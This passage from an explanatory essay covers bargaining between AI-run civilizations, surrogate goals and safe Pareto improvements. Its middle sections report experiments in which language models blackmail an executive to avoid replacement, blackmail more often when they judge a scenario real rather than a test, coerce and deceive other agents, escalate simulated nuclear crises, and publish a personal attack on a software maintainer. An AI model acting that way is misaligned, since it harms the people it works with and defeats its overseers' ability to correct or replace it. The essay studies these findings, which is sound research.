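| Three steps, with or without fine-tuned translation | Close | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

The three-step method had the fewest side effects because it does nothing unless it detects a surrogate threat. It also had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus score much lower on some of these tests, mostly because it refused to answer more often. GPT-4 did as well with the prompt as without it.

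Even a small difference between how often the target gives in to the surrogate threat and to the original matters, but a surrogate that is slightly easier to carry out can make up for it. In Clifton's payoff table, a threatener that expects its target to give in 60 percent of the time gains 2.2 on average. If the target gave in to the surrogate threat 57 percent of the time, the threatener would gain only 1.99 and would have a small reason to prefer the original threat. It would be indifferent if carrying out the surrogate threat lowered its payoff by about 1.5 instead of 2.

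### What the experiment left out

The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than today's. GPT-3.5 declined to translate threats so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results for the three-step method. The models could also only give in or refuse, not make a counteroffer, call the police or retaliate. With three parties, the right surrogate threat may be unclear, because a default threat against one party might draw in another, while burning money would not affect the other.

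The experiment's largest gap is that it had no threatener. The scenarios fixed each threat in advance, so nobody had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or which threat to make. The experiment tested how the target responds, which is only one of the requirements for a surrogate goal.

The three-step method may also be hard for a threatener to trust. It leaves the model itself unchanged and uses surrounding software to make it act as if it were more averse to burning money. David could switch that software off after the threatener had committed itself. Fine-tuning does change the model, but a threatener would still need a way to verify the change.

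### Do language models blackmail people?

The best-known evidence of AI systems making threats comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models from several companies. Each model managed email at a fictional firm and was instructed to promote American interests. The emails revealed that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon with a system that had different goals. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model.

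| Model | Blackmail when the replacement had different goals | Blackmail when the model had no assigned goal and the replacement had the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

In control runs where the models faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals, none of them blackmailed anyone. The models therefore seem to have used blackmail as a means to an end, as civilization A would use suffering. Some models did harm without making a threat. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 told Kyle's wife about the affair to distract him. *It's Just a Small Weapon*, a 2026 paper that uses a version of the test, makes the same distinction in its instructions for judging transcripts, which count a message as blackmail only if it tells the person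 that the release of the information depends on what they do.

These percentages don't show how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. Anthropic repeatedly revised the scenario to make its own models misbehave, and closed off alternatives to blackmail. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody could reach the rest of the board in time. The test also measured only whether a model would make a threat, not whether it would carry one out if the target refused.

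The models may also have suspected a test. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider before acting whether the situation was real, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that it was, and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was in a test. The written reasoning may not reflect what drove the behavior, but the gap gives some reason to think that models would blackmail more often in real situations than in artificial tests.

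### Training the blackmail away

Anthropic later found ways to reduce this behavior. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces it mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. When the model could act on its own in an unfamiliar situation, it fell back on patterns from its original training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

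Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Its average rate of misbehavior across the tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained why the AI was behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people facing ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. In another experiment, training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about admirable AIs, lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

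According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test. But Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored close to zero after training on scenarios much like the test, still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Training a model on the test may therefore remove the evidence of a problem without fixing most of it.

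At least one case has also occurred outside the laboratory. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a free software library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The agent attacked before any bargaining, so this was a threat only if the maintainer had reason to expect further harm.

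### When one AI coerces another

Civilizations would be more likely to deal with each other through AI systems, so a person is an unusual target. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested coercion between AI systems more directly by telling some AI agents to coerce others. In one setting, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. The coercing agent's threats were believable because it had tools for penalizing the other agent, which could see when those tools were used.

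The coercing agent got its preferred time in 53.5 percent of runs, and 44.7 percent ended with no meeting. Agents that negotiated fairly got their preferred time in only 2.7 percent of runs. Many talks failed because the target, most often Claude Sonnet 4.6, offered a compromise and the coercing agent held out for more. These were bargaining failures, like the one between the two stubborn scheduling programs that DiGiovanni and colleagues described. The share of runs that ended with no meeting may be somewhat too high, because these negotiations were limited to 8 turns instead of the usual 12.

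Coercion barely helped the agents that used it. Smith and colleagues gave an agent 1 point for its preferred meeting time, half a point for an acceptable one, and nothing for a bad time or no meeting. The coercing agents averaged about 0.54, while an agent that always settled for an acceptable time would have scored 0.5. Coercion improved the average result in 9 of the 18 pairings of models and worsened it in 7. Lying worked much better. Agents told to deceive got their preferred time in 69.7 percent of runs, and only 13.4 percent of their negotiations failed.

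The models differed greatly in how often they made threats, even when instructed to coerce. Across all the settings, Claude Opus 4.6 made a threat in 17 of 2,221 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240. In the settings where one agent reviewed another's work, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats almost every time. It is hard to tell how much the threats themselves achieved, because the agents nearly always argued their case as well, and many also made false claims.

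### Simulated nuclear crises

The scheduling agents had little at stake. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced their intentions, then simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement.

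Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down. After one side took a nuclear step, from raising an alert to launching weapons, the other side de-escalated 25 percent of the time. When the step was the use of tactical (smaller, battlefield) nuclear weapons or something more severe, the figure was 18 percent. De-escalating meant only acting less aggressively. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession, even when it was losing.

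| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Games that reached all-out nuclear war through its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. In GPT-5.2's two cases, the model chose a less extreme action, and a random accident built into the game escalated it. Deadlines seemed to have a large effect on GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This would be worrying for threats with time limits, although the games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may explain part of the difference.

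Payne also argues that believable threats can speed up a conflict. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4, which rated each other highly credible, reached nuclear use by turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as credible, and their game lasted 40 turns. The evidence is weak because each pairing played only one game.

The design probably encouraged escalation. Every game had a winner and a loser, which rewarded relative standing, much as competitive training might favor spite. The instructions also described one leader as risk-tolerant. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) raises the further doubt that all of Payne's games were in English, and a model may show more restraint in a language with different cultural associations.

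### How much carries over to civilizations?

The rates hardly carry over to AIs in other civilizations. Claude's blackmail rate in the test fell from 96 percent to zero across successive models within about a year, because Anthropic changed how it trained them. An AI running a distant civilization might have been trained in an entirely different way, and without any human writing. The more general finding, that some systems will use leverage to pursue a goal when they see no other way, seems more likely to apply elsewhere, because it depends less on what a particular system learned from human writing. However, it comes only from scenarios that researchers designed to bring out the behavior.

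The experiment gives modest grounds for optimism about one part of making surrogate goals work. Even weak models could respond to two very different threats in nearly the same way, and more capable ones would probably make fewer mistakes in detecting and translating threats. But the three-step method works by hiding the real threat from the model that responds. An AI that governed civilization B would presumably know about its own surrogate goal, so it would have to respond the same way while knowing that only platinum spheres were at stake.

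None of these studies involved a threat to create suffering minds, or a threatener that had to choose between threatening a target's original goal and threatening its surrogate goal. The second situation would be fairly easy to test. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from a target with each kind of threat. Researchers could also let those agents choose which threat to make, and vary how much they can find out about the target's goals.

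## Can rivals agree in advance to make conflict less harmful?

B can adopt a surrogate goal on its own. If A is willing to cooperate, the two could also agree, before any dispute, to bargain exactly as they otherwise would have but to make a breakdown less destructive. Armies have occasionally done something similar by sending out two champions to fight in place of everyone else. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites single combat as a precedent in its research agenda on such agreements, and suggests that AI systems could honor the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. (A war simulated in enough detail might itself contain minds that suffer.)

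Researchers call an agreement like this a safe Pareto improvement, or SPI. Each party judges an ordinary compromise against what it expects to get without one, so if A and B both expect to win, no compromise looks good to both. An SPI leaves each party at least as well off as it would have been in the original contest, however that contest would have gone. A and B can therefore both accept it even if they disagree about who would have won.

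### The same contest with a milder ending

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea with an example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each can demand the desert or hold back, with or without an army. A country with an army can invade one without, so each is better off raising an army whatever the other does. If one country demands the desert and the other holds back, the first gets a payoff of 2 and the second gets 0. If both hold back, they get 1 each, and if both demand it, they fight a devastating war.

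The countries leave the decision to expert representatives and have no idea what the representatives will do, but the countries can still improve the result. Each country tells its representative not to raise an army and to treat conflicting demands as if they meant war, perhaps under a contract that pays the representative accordingly. The representatives then face the same choice as before, so they should make the same decisions. If they would have gone to war, they now both demand the desert without armies, which harms neither country. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the matching one, since otherwise one country could keep its army and invade.

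Write Π(*G*) for the outcome when the representatives play a game *G*, and *u* for the payoffs to the countries themselves. A new game *G′* is an SPI on *G* if, for every party,

*u*(Π(*G′*)) ≥ *u*(Π(*G*)) with certainty.

Nobody knows what Π(*G*) will be, so Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about how representatives play. First, representatives never choose a strictly dominated option, one that is worse than some other option whatever the other side does, and removing such an option doesn't affect their play. Second, they play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if one becomes the other after relabeling the options, multiplying each party's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant.

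To show that the assumptions are consistent, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each representative owns a book with one page for every possible game structure. The representative crosses out the dominated options, finds the page that matches what is left, and follows its advice. Real negotiators might react differently to an army and an ambassador even when the payoffs are the same. The assumption about dominated options also becomes implausible if representatives can make further commitments of their own. This makes the theory harder to apply to threats, which depend on commitments, but it can still apply if the game lists every available commitment as an option, as Clifton's payoff table does with A's threat.

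Surrogate goals are a special case in which only the target, B, has to change its representative's instructions. If making platinum spheres lowers A's payoff as much as creating suffering does, then when A carries out a threat to make spheres, A still gets −2, but B gets 0 by its original goals instead of the −10 in Clifton's table. The other payoffs stay the same, so neither side is worse off, however they would have played.

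*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the idea to anyone who decides which game others will play. For example, someone might choose between letting two people play Chicken and giving each of them $5. Which is better usually depends on how they would play Chicken, but for some pairs of games, one is better however people play. The founders of a civilization would face this kind of choice when writing instructions for agents they would never hear from again.

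### Playing for tokens

The two countries need control over what their representatives want, and each has to be able to check what the other has done. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* avoids these requirements with token games, which the parties can play themselves. Each side secretly writes down a move, and they reveal their moves together. The moves have no effect by themselves, but the parties have committed to taking particular real actions for each combination of moves. Others can check afterwards whether they kept that commitment.

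Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. Each driver can dare or swerve, and driver 2 can also concede. If driver 2 concedes, driver 1 gets a payoff of 8 and driver 2 gets 0. Driver 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so has no reason to concede without an agreement. But conceding produces the largest total payoff, which the drivers can share by agreement.

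| Moves (driver 1, driver 2) | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs | What the drivers really do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots between both daring and both swerving |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Driver 2 concedes and driver 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Driver 2 concedes and driver 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Driver 2 concedes and driver 1 pays 4 |

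Each payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. The payoff from mutual disaster rises from −9 to −2, and no outcome is worse for anyone. Because the same formula applies to every payoff, the drivers' incentives stay the same. For example, both games have an equilibrium in which each driver dares one time in six, but the average payoff in that equilibrium rises from about 2.7 in the original game to about 3.8 in the token game.

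The drivers can make the disaster milder only up to a point. If both drivers got 4 when they both dared, each would do better by daring whatever the other did, so both would always dare. The countries in the desert dispute avoid this limit because their representatives still treat the harmless clash as if it were a war.

An SPI also protects only the parties to it. To bring the payoff for mutual daring to −2, the drivers' lottery has to include a real crash 5 times in 12. If the disaster were the creation of suffering minds, A and B could both prefer the new arrangement and still create those minds 5 times in 12. The drivers could reach the same −2 by both swerving and then each throwing away 5, which would harm nobody else. Anyone mainly concerned with suffering would prefer the second version, but the drivers have no reason to.

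### Burning money, side payments and bets

Throwing away one's own wealth, or "money burning", can also make an SPI possible. Suppose one outcome of a contest gives player 1 a payoff of 4 and player 2 a payoff of 0, and the agreement is meant to raise player 1's payoff to 5. The only way to do this may be an arrangement that gives both players 5. Keeping the 5 would change player 2's incentives and therefore how it plays, so player 2 burns it and ends up with 0, as before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in two-player games where an ordinary token game can't help, money burning can benefit at most one of the players.

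Side payments help more often. In a version of Chicken where nobody can concede and driver 1 gets 6 for winning, payments make it possible to raise driver 1's crash payoff from −9 to −6 without changing any of driver 2's payoffs.

Payments don't help if driver 1 gets only 5 for winning, because every outcome except the crash then has the same total of 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by bringing in an outside bettor. The drivers agree that they will both really swerve, however their tokens are marked, so they never crash. They then adjust their payoffs to what the marked moves would have given them. If both tokens are marked "dare", each driver has to end up at −9, which leaves 24 units over. Keeping these units would change the contest, so the drivers sell the right to them beforehand and split the money. A bettor who thinks each driver will dare one time in six expects to collect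 the 24 units once in 36 games, and should pay up to two thirds of a unit.

The bettor must have no influence over the game. The drivers must also avoid making other commitments before the sale, since they could use them to raise the price by making mutual daring more likely. Someone has to hide the price from the drivers until the game is over, because it would reveal how the bettor expects them to play. If no outsider is willing to estimate the odds, two unrelated pairs of rivals can swap their leftover units instead.

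Clifton's payoff table shows how much the outside party can matter. If A's threat succeeds, A gets 5 and B gets −5. If A makes no threat, both get 0. Both outcomes total 0, the largest total in the table, so raising one party's payoff in either would lower the other's. So neither outcome can change. Formulas like 0.5*v* + 2.5 are linear, and a linear formula that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged. The executed threat therefore stays at −2 for A and −10 for B, and token games can't help even with money burning or payments.

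A and B could sign a contract with a bettor under which A will never build the minds. If A threatened and B refused, A would pay the bettor 2 and B would pay 10. A bettor who thought this had a 10 percent chance of happening would pay up to 1.2 for the contract. There would be no suffering, and A and B would have the same reasons as before to threaten, refuse or give in.

### How often would an agreement exist?

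Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested all their methods except the bettors on 350,000 random two-player games, 50,000 for each size from 3 to 9 options per player. Each payoff was a random number between 0 and 1.

| Kind of agreement | Share of games where an SPI exists |
|---|---|
| One fixed plan | 7.5% |
| One fixed plan, with payments | 10.1% |
| Changing what representatives want | 6.4% |
| Changing what representatives want, with payments | 12.1% |
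| Token game | 9.0% |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% |

Token games with payments did far better than any other method tested, though in 71 percent of the games where they worked, only one of the players could gain. Outside bettors were not tested, but a theorem shows that if a suitable bettor exists, an SPI exists in almost any game whose outcomes differ in total payoff.

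The 46 percent figure is probably too optimistic for disputes over territory. Two outcomes in a random game almost never have exactly the same total, but when two parties divide a fixed prize, every peaceful division may have the same total. Payments then fail for the same reason as in Clifton's table.

The parties could do better if they could prove what they would have done without an agreement. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* shows that they could then directly replace the wasteful outcomes and keep the rest. An SPI would exist whenever the original contest, after removing dominated options, could end in an outcome that could be improved for one party without hurting the other. People can rarely prove this, but computer programs that can read each other's code might be able to.

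### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues study whether each party would choose an SPI for itself when both submit programs of this kind. In their scheduling example, two programs that never yield end up with no meeting. Their remedy is a renegotiation program, which first computes what would happen if both sides followed their original plans. If the result is wasteful and the other program also renegotiates, each program proposes an improvement, and they adopt it if their proposals match. Otherwise they follow their original plans.

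In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a powerful successor. One demands a 50 percent share for its own values. The other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Versions of these systems that can renegotiate make the same demands, but if the talks fail, both try to seize control without using the device.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each party will weakly prefer to add renegotiation to its plan if it is certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. More exactly, a program that doesn't end up renegotiating has to treat a renegotiator just as it would have treated the original plan. Under that condition, if the other side doesn't renegotiate or proposes something else, the party gets what it would have got anyway. If the proposals match, it does at least as well and perhaps better.

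But the proposals still have to match, so the parties could again fail to coordinate. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. A fixed rule then picks an outcome from the overlap between the sets.

They also show how each party can secure a minimum payoff. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Each party's floor is the lowest payoff it gets across all efficient outcomes, and the Pareto meet minimum is the pair of these floors. In the scheduling example, one slot gives the owners 3 and 1, another gives them 1 and 3, and a third gives them 1 each. Both floors are 1, so the third slot provides the Pareto meet minimum. Each owner gets the same payoff there as by giving in completely, but more than the 0 they would get with no meeting.

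A party can safely accept improvements that raise the other side no higher than its floor. The other side could have had that much by giving in completely, so it has little reason to bargain harder. If both parties accept all such improvements, the sets of outcomes they accept overlap and neither ends up below its floor. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that this guarantee can't be much stronger. Even after many rounds of renegotiation, the parties may end up barely above their floors, because each makes tiny concessions while expecting the other to give way at the end.

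In Clifton's table, B's floor is −5, its payoff from giving in, and A's is 0, its payoff from making no threat. If A threatened and B refused, renegotiation would raise B's payoff from −10 to at least −5 and A's from −2 to at least 0. A and B could do this by leaving three of B's galaxies unused forever. A wouldn't build the minds or get the galaxies, and B would be as badly off as if it had given in.

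### Reasons to hold out

This last example becomes less reassuring if A and B know about the arrangement in advance. Without it, threatening is worthwhile for A only if B's chance of giving in is above two in seven. With it, A loses nothing when B refuses, so any chance is enough. B now loses 5 whether it refuses or gives in, so it has no particular reason to give in. A could end up routinely making threats that B refuses, and each time B would lose three galaxies to a threat that A might not otherwise have made.

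This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares the result with what the same original plans would have produced. But as in Kovařík's objection to surrogate goals, the parties might choose more aggressive plans because they expect the SPI to soften the consequences. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two possible safeguards. The first requires a party to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused to take part in the SPI. The second requires it to make the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would refuse. A party that demands 60 percent whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50 percent had it known there would be no SPI, meets the first requirement but not the second. The agenda leaves open which safeguard the parties would insist on.

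The agenda also identifies a weakness in the published renegotiation program. The program offers its fallback even to opponents who renegotiate more aggressively, who then have little to lose. Offering the fallback only to opponents who don't bargain harder seems to solve this, but the Center on Long-Term Risk has yet to confirm it formally. A party might also refuse to use SPIs and demand more from anyone known to use them.

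Even willing parties may disagree about which SPI to adopt. In the Chicken example with the option to concede, the drivers could instead add 2 to each of driver 1's payoffs and leave driver 2's unchanged. No outcome would be worse for anyone, but driver 1 would get all the benefit, and driver 2 would prefer the reverse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found such disputes in 8 percent of all their random games when they allowed token games with payments, compared with 0.2 percent when the parties could only change what their representatives wanted. In the disputed games with tokens and payments, if one player got its favorite SPI, the other got on average only 9 percent of the most it could have gained. Under Nash's bargaining rule, each would get about 62 percent. If the parties can't agree, they still face the original contest and its dangers.

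The Pareto meet minimum partly solves this problem, because the parties can secure their minimum payoffs without first agreeing on a single safe Pareto improvement (SPI). But this requires the parties to hold the beliefs about punishment described above and to act through programs that can read each other.

### Could distant civilizations do this?

The two countries in the desert dispute could sign contracts enforced by courts or by their reputations. A and B have no court, and reputations form too slowly to help between home planets, where even agreeing on the rules of a token game could take a billion years. Distance would help in one way. If each side sent its move before the other's could arrive, neither could base its move on the other's.

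The delay also leaves more time for a commitment race to end in incompatible demands. The parties could promise to back down if their demands conflicted, but the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that each might fear the other would exploit such a promise by demanding more.

Outposts at the frontier could exchange programs and agree on rules within decades if they had authority from home and could verify each other's programs. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that each program can recognize the other as a renegotiator and that both use the same rule for choosing from the overlap. Agents that had never met would not share a programming language or such a rule. They could probably agree on these once they met, since neither side gains from one choice over another.

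An outside bettor would be harder to find, because it would have to be a third civilization, C, that could pay A and B beforehand and collect from them afterwards. In the grabby aliens model, A and B would have other neighbors, but C might not be neutral. If C cares about suffering, A's threat puts pressure on C as well. If C doesn't care, then after buying the contract it profits whenever A threatens and B refuses, so it has a reason to encourage both. Rival powers that all came from Earth might have an easier time, because they could set up the contracts while they still shared laws and markets.

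A also has less reason than B to take part. Suppose B gives in 60 percent of the time, and an SPI would spare A the loss from carrying out its threat when B refuses. With Clifton's payoffs, the SPI would raise A's average gain from a threat from 2.2 to 3, and A would still come out ahead unless B became at least 16 percentage points less likely to give in. But if that loss were only 0.1, the SPI would raise A's average gain from 2.96 to 3, and A would be worse off if B became even one percentage point less likely to give in.

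## Can anything done today make such threats less likely?

If the estimates of Hanson and colleagues are right, our descendants won't meet another expanding civilization for at least 200 million years. By then they should know far more than we do about bargaining and their neighbors, so preparing now may seem pointless.

The usual reply is that some decisions made this century could still be in force when the civilizations meet. DiGiovanni's beginner's guide to s-risks describes persistent states, which the world rarely or never leaves once it enters them. An AI judges any proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has, so it will usually try to prevent the change. If the first AI able to outcompete all others protected its goals in this way, they could last indefinitely. People today would then need to predict the effects of their actions only until that AI took over, perhaps decades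 from now.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to have such lasting effects. MacAskill's summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, lists possible causes, including institutions enforced by AI, the settlement of space and the ability to modify oneself. MacAskill isn't very confident that these will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to be worth influencing.

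An AI that keeps its goals can still become wiser about how to pursue them, so the reply works best for traits and commitments that wisdom wouldn't undo. Learning more about bargaining wouldn't make a spiteful AI want to stop being spiteful, or release an AI from a binding commitment it had already made.

The objection is also weaker when the rival powers all come from Earth. They might threaten each other long before anyone met aliens, and people today could influence both sides.

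### Would we know which changes help?

Even if the effects of our choices last, we may be unable to tell which choices reduce the risk, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. DiGiovanni accepts in the guide that it may be very hard to identify which persistent states are more likely to lead to s-risks.

Promoting concern for suffering could at first make such threats more likely. The guide suggests promoting it because no s-risk could occur if those with most of the power cared enough to prevent it. But a threat of suffering needs one side that cares and another that doesn't. If a share *x* of all powers cares and powers meet at random, the share of such meetings is 2*x*(1 − *x*). Raising *x* from 10 to 20 percent increases the share of such meetings from 18 to 32 percent. It starts to fall only when more than half of all powers care.

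Doubt about whether a measure would lower or raise the risk greatly reduces its expected benefit. If it has a 55 percent chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 45 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is only a tenth of that amount. In practice, nobody can say whether the chance of helping is 55 percent or 45 percent.

Some researchers who study s-risks take this problem seriously. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), summarized on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé develop an alternative to weighing all consequences. In one version, you set aside everyone for whom you can't tell which option is better and decide by the effects on everyone else. They argue that this favors helping in the near term over trying to influence the distant future.

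DiGiovanni's guide also suggests leaving the hardest decisions to later generations and helping them prepare, since they will have more information but less time. This avoids having to predict the details of a threat, but it works only if those generations still have control.

### Making AI systems less spiteful

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) focuses on spite because AIs tend to protect their preferences, including any preference for harming others. Removing spite early might therefore have a lasting effect even if developers otherwise failed to give the AI its intended goals.

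Since training that rewards beating opponents can favor spite, Macé and colleagues suggest selecting AI systems by their own scores rather than their lead over others. Developers could also replace some contests with noncompetitive tasks that teach the same skills, and filter spiteful behavior out of the human examples from which an AI learns. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* raises a similar issue about research tournaments, where a designer gains by making other programs do badly if only the top program wins a prize.

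Developers would also have to search for situations that provoke the AI, because ordinary training can miss vengefulness. Suppose several AI systems cooperate because each would punish a betrayal forever. No betrayal occurs during training, so the punishment never happens and training doesn't correct it for being too harsh.

An AI needs to punish some behavior to deter it, and Macé and colleagues say researchers still need good tests for telling such punishment apart from spite. Their proposal to make AIs less spiteful could also backfire, because rivals may offer worse deals to an AI that seems less spiteful. They expect this effect to be small, since rivals may not know how spiteful the AI is or may have already fixed their demands. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

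Changing an AI's training can also have unintended effects. In a 2026 *Nature* paper listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code. The models then behaved badly on unrelated questions in up to half of cases, and some claimed that AI should enslave humans. In another experiment on the same list, training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in subjects such as music and architecture led it to give misaligned answers 15.9 percent of the time.

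One possible safeguard is inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it afterwards. The trained model shows less of the trait, perhaps because the instruction accounts for the behavior, so training changes the model's general behavior less. Developers might use this when they can't avoid training a model on competitive games. But later research found that prompts similar to the instruction can still bring the trait out.

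Removing spite entirely would still leave most of the danger. In the earlier model of demands, A carries out its threat 40 percent of the time if it has no spite and 47 percent if it is mildly spiteful.

### Avoiding hasty commitments

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda proposes testing AI models for a tendency to make irreversible commitments that could lead to conflict. In it, DiGiovanni gives the example of two AI systems dividing a resource, each of which can bind its successor to demand 60 percent. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may bind their successors before either discovers the conflict. The tests would check whether a model recommends such commitments, and whether it looks for alternatives such as SPIs when it has the time and tools to do so.

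The center plans to share clear failures with safety teams at AI companies. The fixes could be simple, such as including good explanations of SPIs in training data or giving AI systems a checklist of mistakes to avoid. DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but thinks this is uncertain enough, and the stakes high enough, to justify work to make it more likely. It is unclear how much tests of current models will reveal about future ones.

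A rule that sounds cautious can also remove useful options. Developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because no human would be left to approve it. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any human.

Telling AI systems to avoid all commitments for now would not be safe either, since surrogate goals may have to come first and a rival may not wait to make its own commitments. Developers would therefore need to know which commitments to avoid. Forethought's *Better Futures* series proposes explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. An expiry date would limit the harm from a bad commitment, but if B promised to refuse threats for only a million years, A could wait until the promise expired before making its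 threat.

### Recognizing threats and learning to cooperate

An AI that could tell threats from honest offers could refuse the threats without giving up trade. Dormant surrogate goals depend on this ability, and some language models tested with surrogate goals had to detect when someone was threatening to burn money. Nobody seems to have published a plan for training AI systems to recognize threats in general.

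Such training would need examples with known answers, and the answer depends on what the other party would have done if it had nothing to gain. In a simulation, developers could find out by running the other party again with nobody to extort. An AI trained this way might still misjudge a civilization unlike any in its simulations. If it saw threats where there were none, it would miss good trades and might start conflicts. If A learned how the AI made these judgments, A could design threats that looked like offers. An AI that understands threats well might also become better at making them.

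Researchers studying cooperation between AI systems look for bargaining methods that each system would have its own reasons to adopt. DiGiovanni recommends coordination between AI companies, because systems trained separately might have incompatible standards for bargaining. For rival powers from Earth, this work could change the behavior of both sides before they leave Earth. It could also backfire, because the tools that make promises credible make threats credible too.

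### Compromise before settling space

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik suggests that groups with different values should divide up the future before sending out the first probes. In his example, deep ecologists and animal welfarists race to control the first general AI. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while the animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most habitats disappear. Each group has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

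Instead, they could agree to remove 60 percent of suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least. If both sides value this outcome at 60, they prefer it to the race. A group might still prefer to gamble if its gains rise faster than its resources. For example, if value grows with the square of resources, an even chance of getting everything is worth half the maximum, while a guaranteed half of the resources is worth only a quarter. Tomasik thinks such groups are rare.

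The groups could take separate regions of space, or send out probes that spread an agreed mixture of their values everywhere. Tomasik points out that the mixture would stop anyone from cheating by settling more than their share. Groups living side by side could also watch each other, whereas a distant galaxy could destroy inspectors sent to check on it. But living side by side would also make threats easier, because neighbors could exchange a demand and an answer much faster than distant groups could. Tomasik estimates that a round of talks would take 110 million years across the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and 100,000 years within the Milky Way.

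Tomasik would not settle too early for too little, because a small movement that expects to grow may get better terms later. Moorhouse and MacAskill's Forethought essay gives a reason to bargain sooner. People may now be satisfied with a limited amount of many goods, but once they are very rich, their remaining wants may grow as their resources do.

Early bargaining could encourage threats. Tomasik accepts that the more powerful side will get more of what it wants. If power includes the ability to cause suffering, each group has a reason to develop that ability before the talks. The CoCo value creates the same incentive. Tomasik also acknowledges that a deal made on Earth would not cover any aliens our descendants met.

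Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying widespread settlement and restricting the seizure of resources beyond Earth. Otherwise, one country or company might gain perhaps a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from the sun, and dominate the rest without fighting. A delay would also allow more time to agree on rules about threats. But if only careful groups waited, less careful ones would get a head start.

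Waiting would also leave more galaxies to other civilizations. DiGiovanni's guide notes that if these civilizations care less than humans do about preventing suffering, human settlement of space could reduce the suffering they cause, though it could also lead to conflict with them.

### Could a law ban threats?

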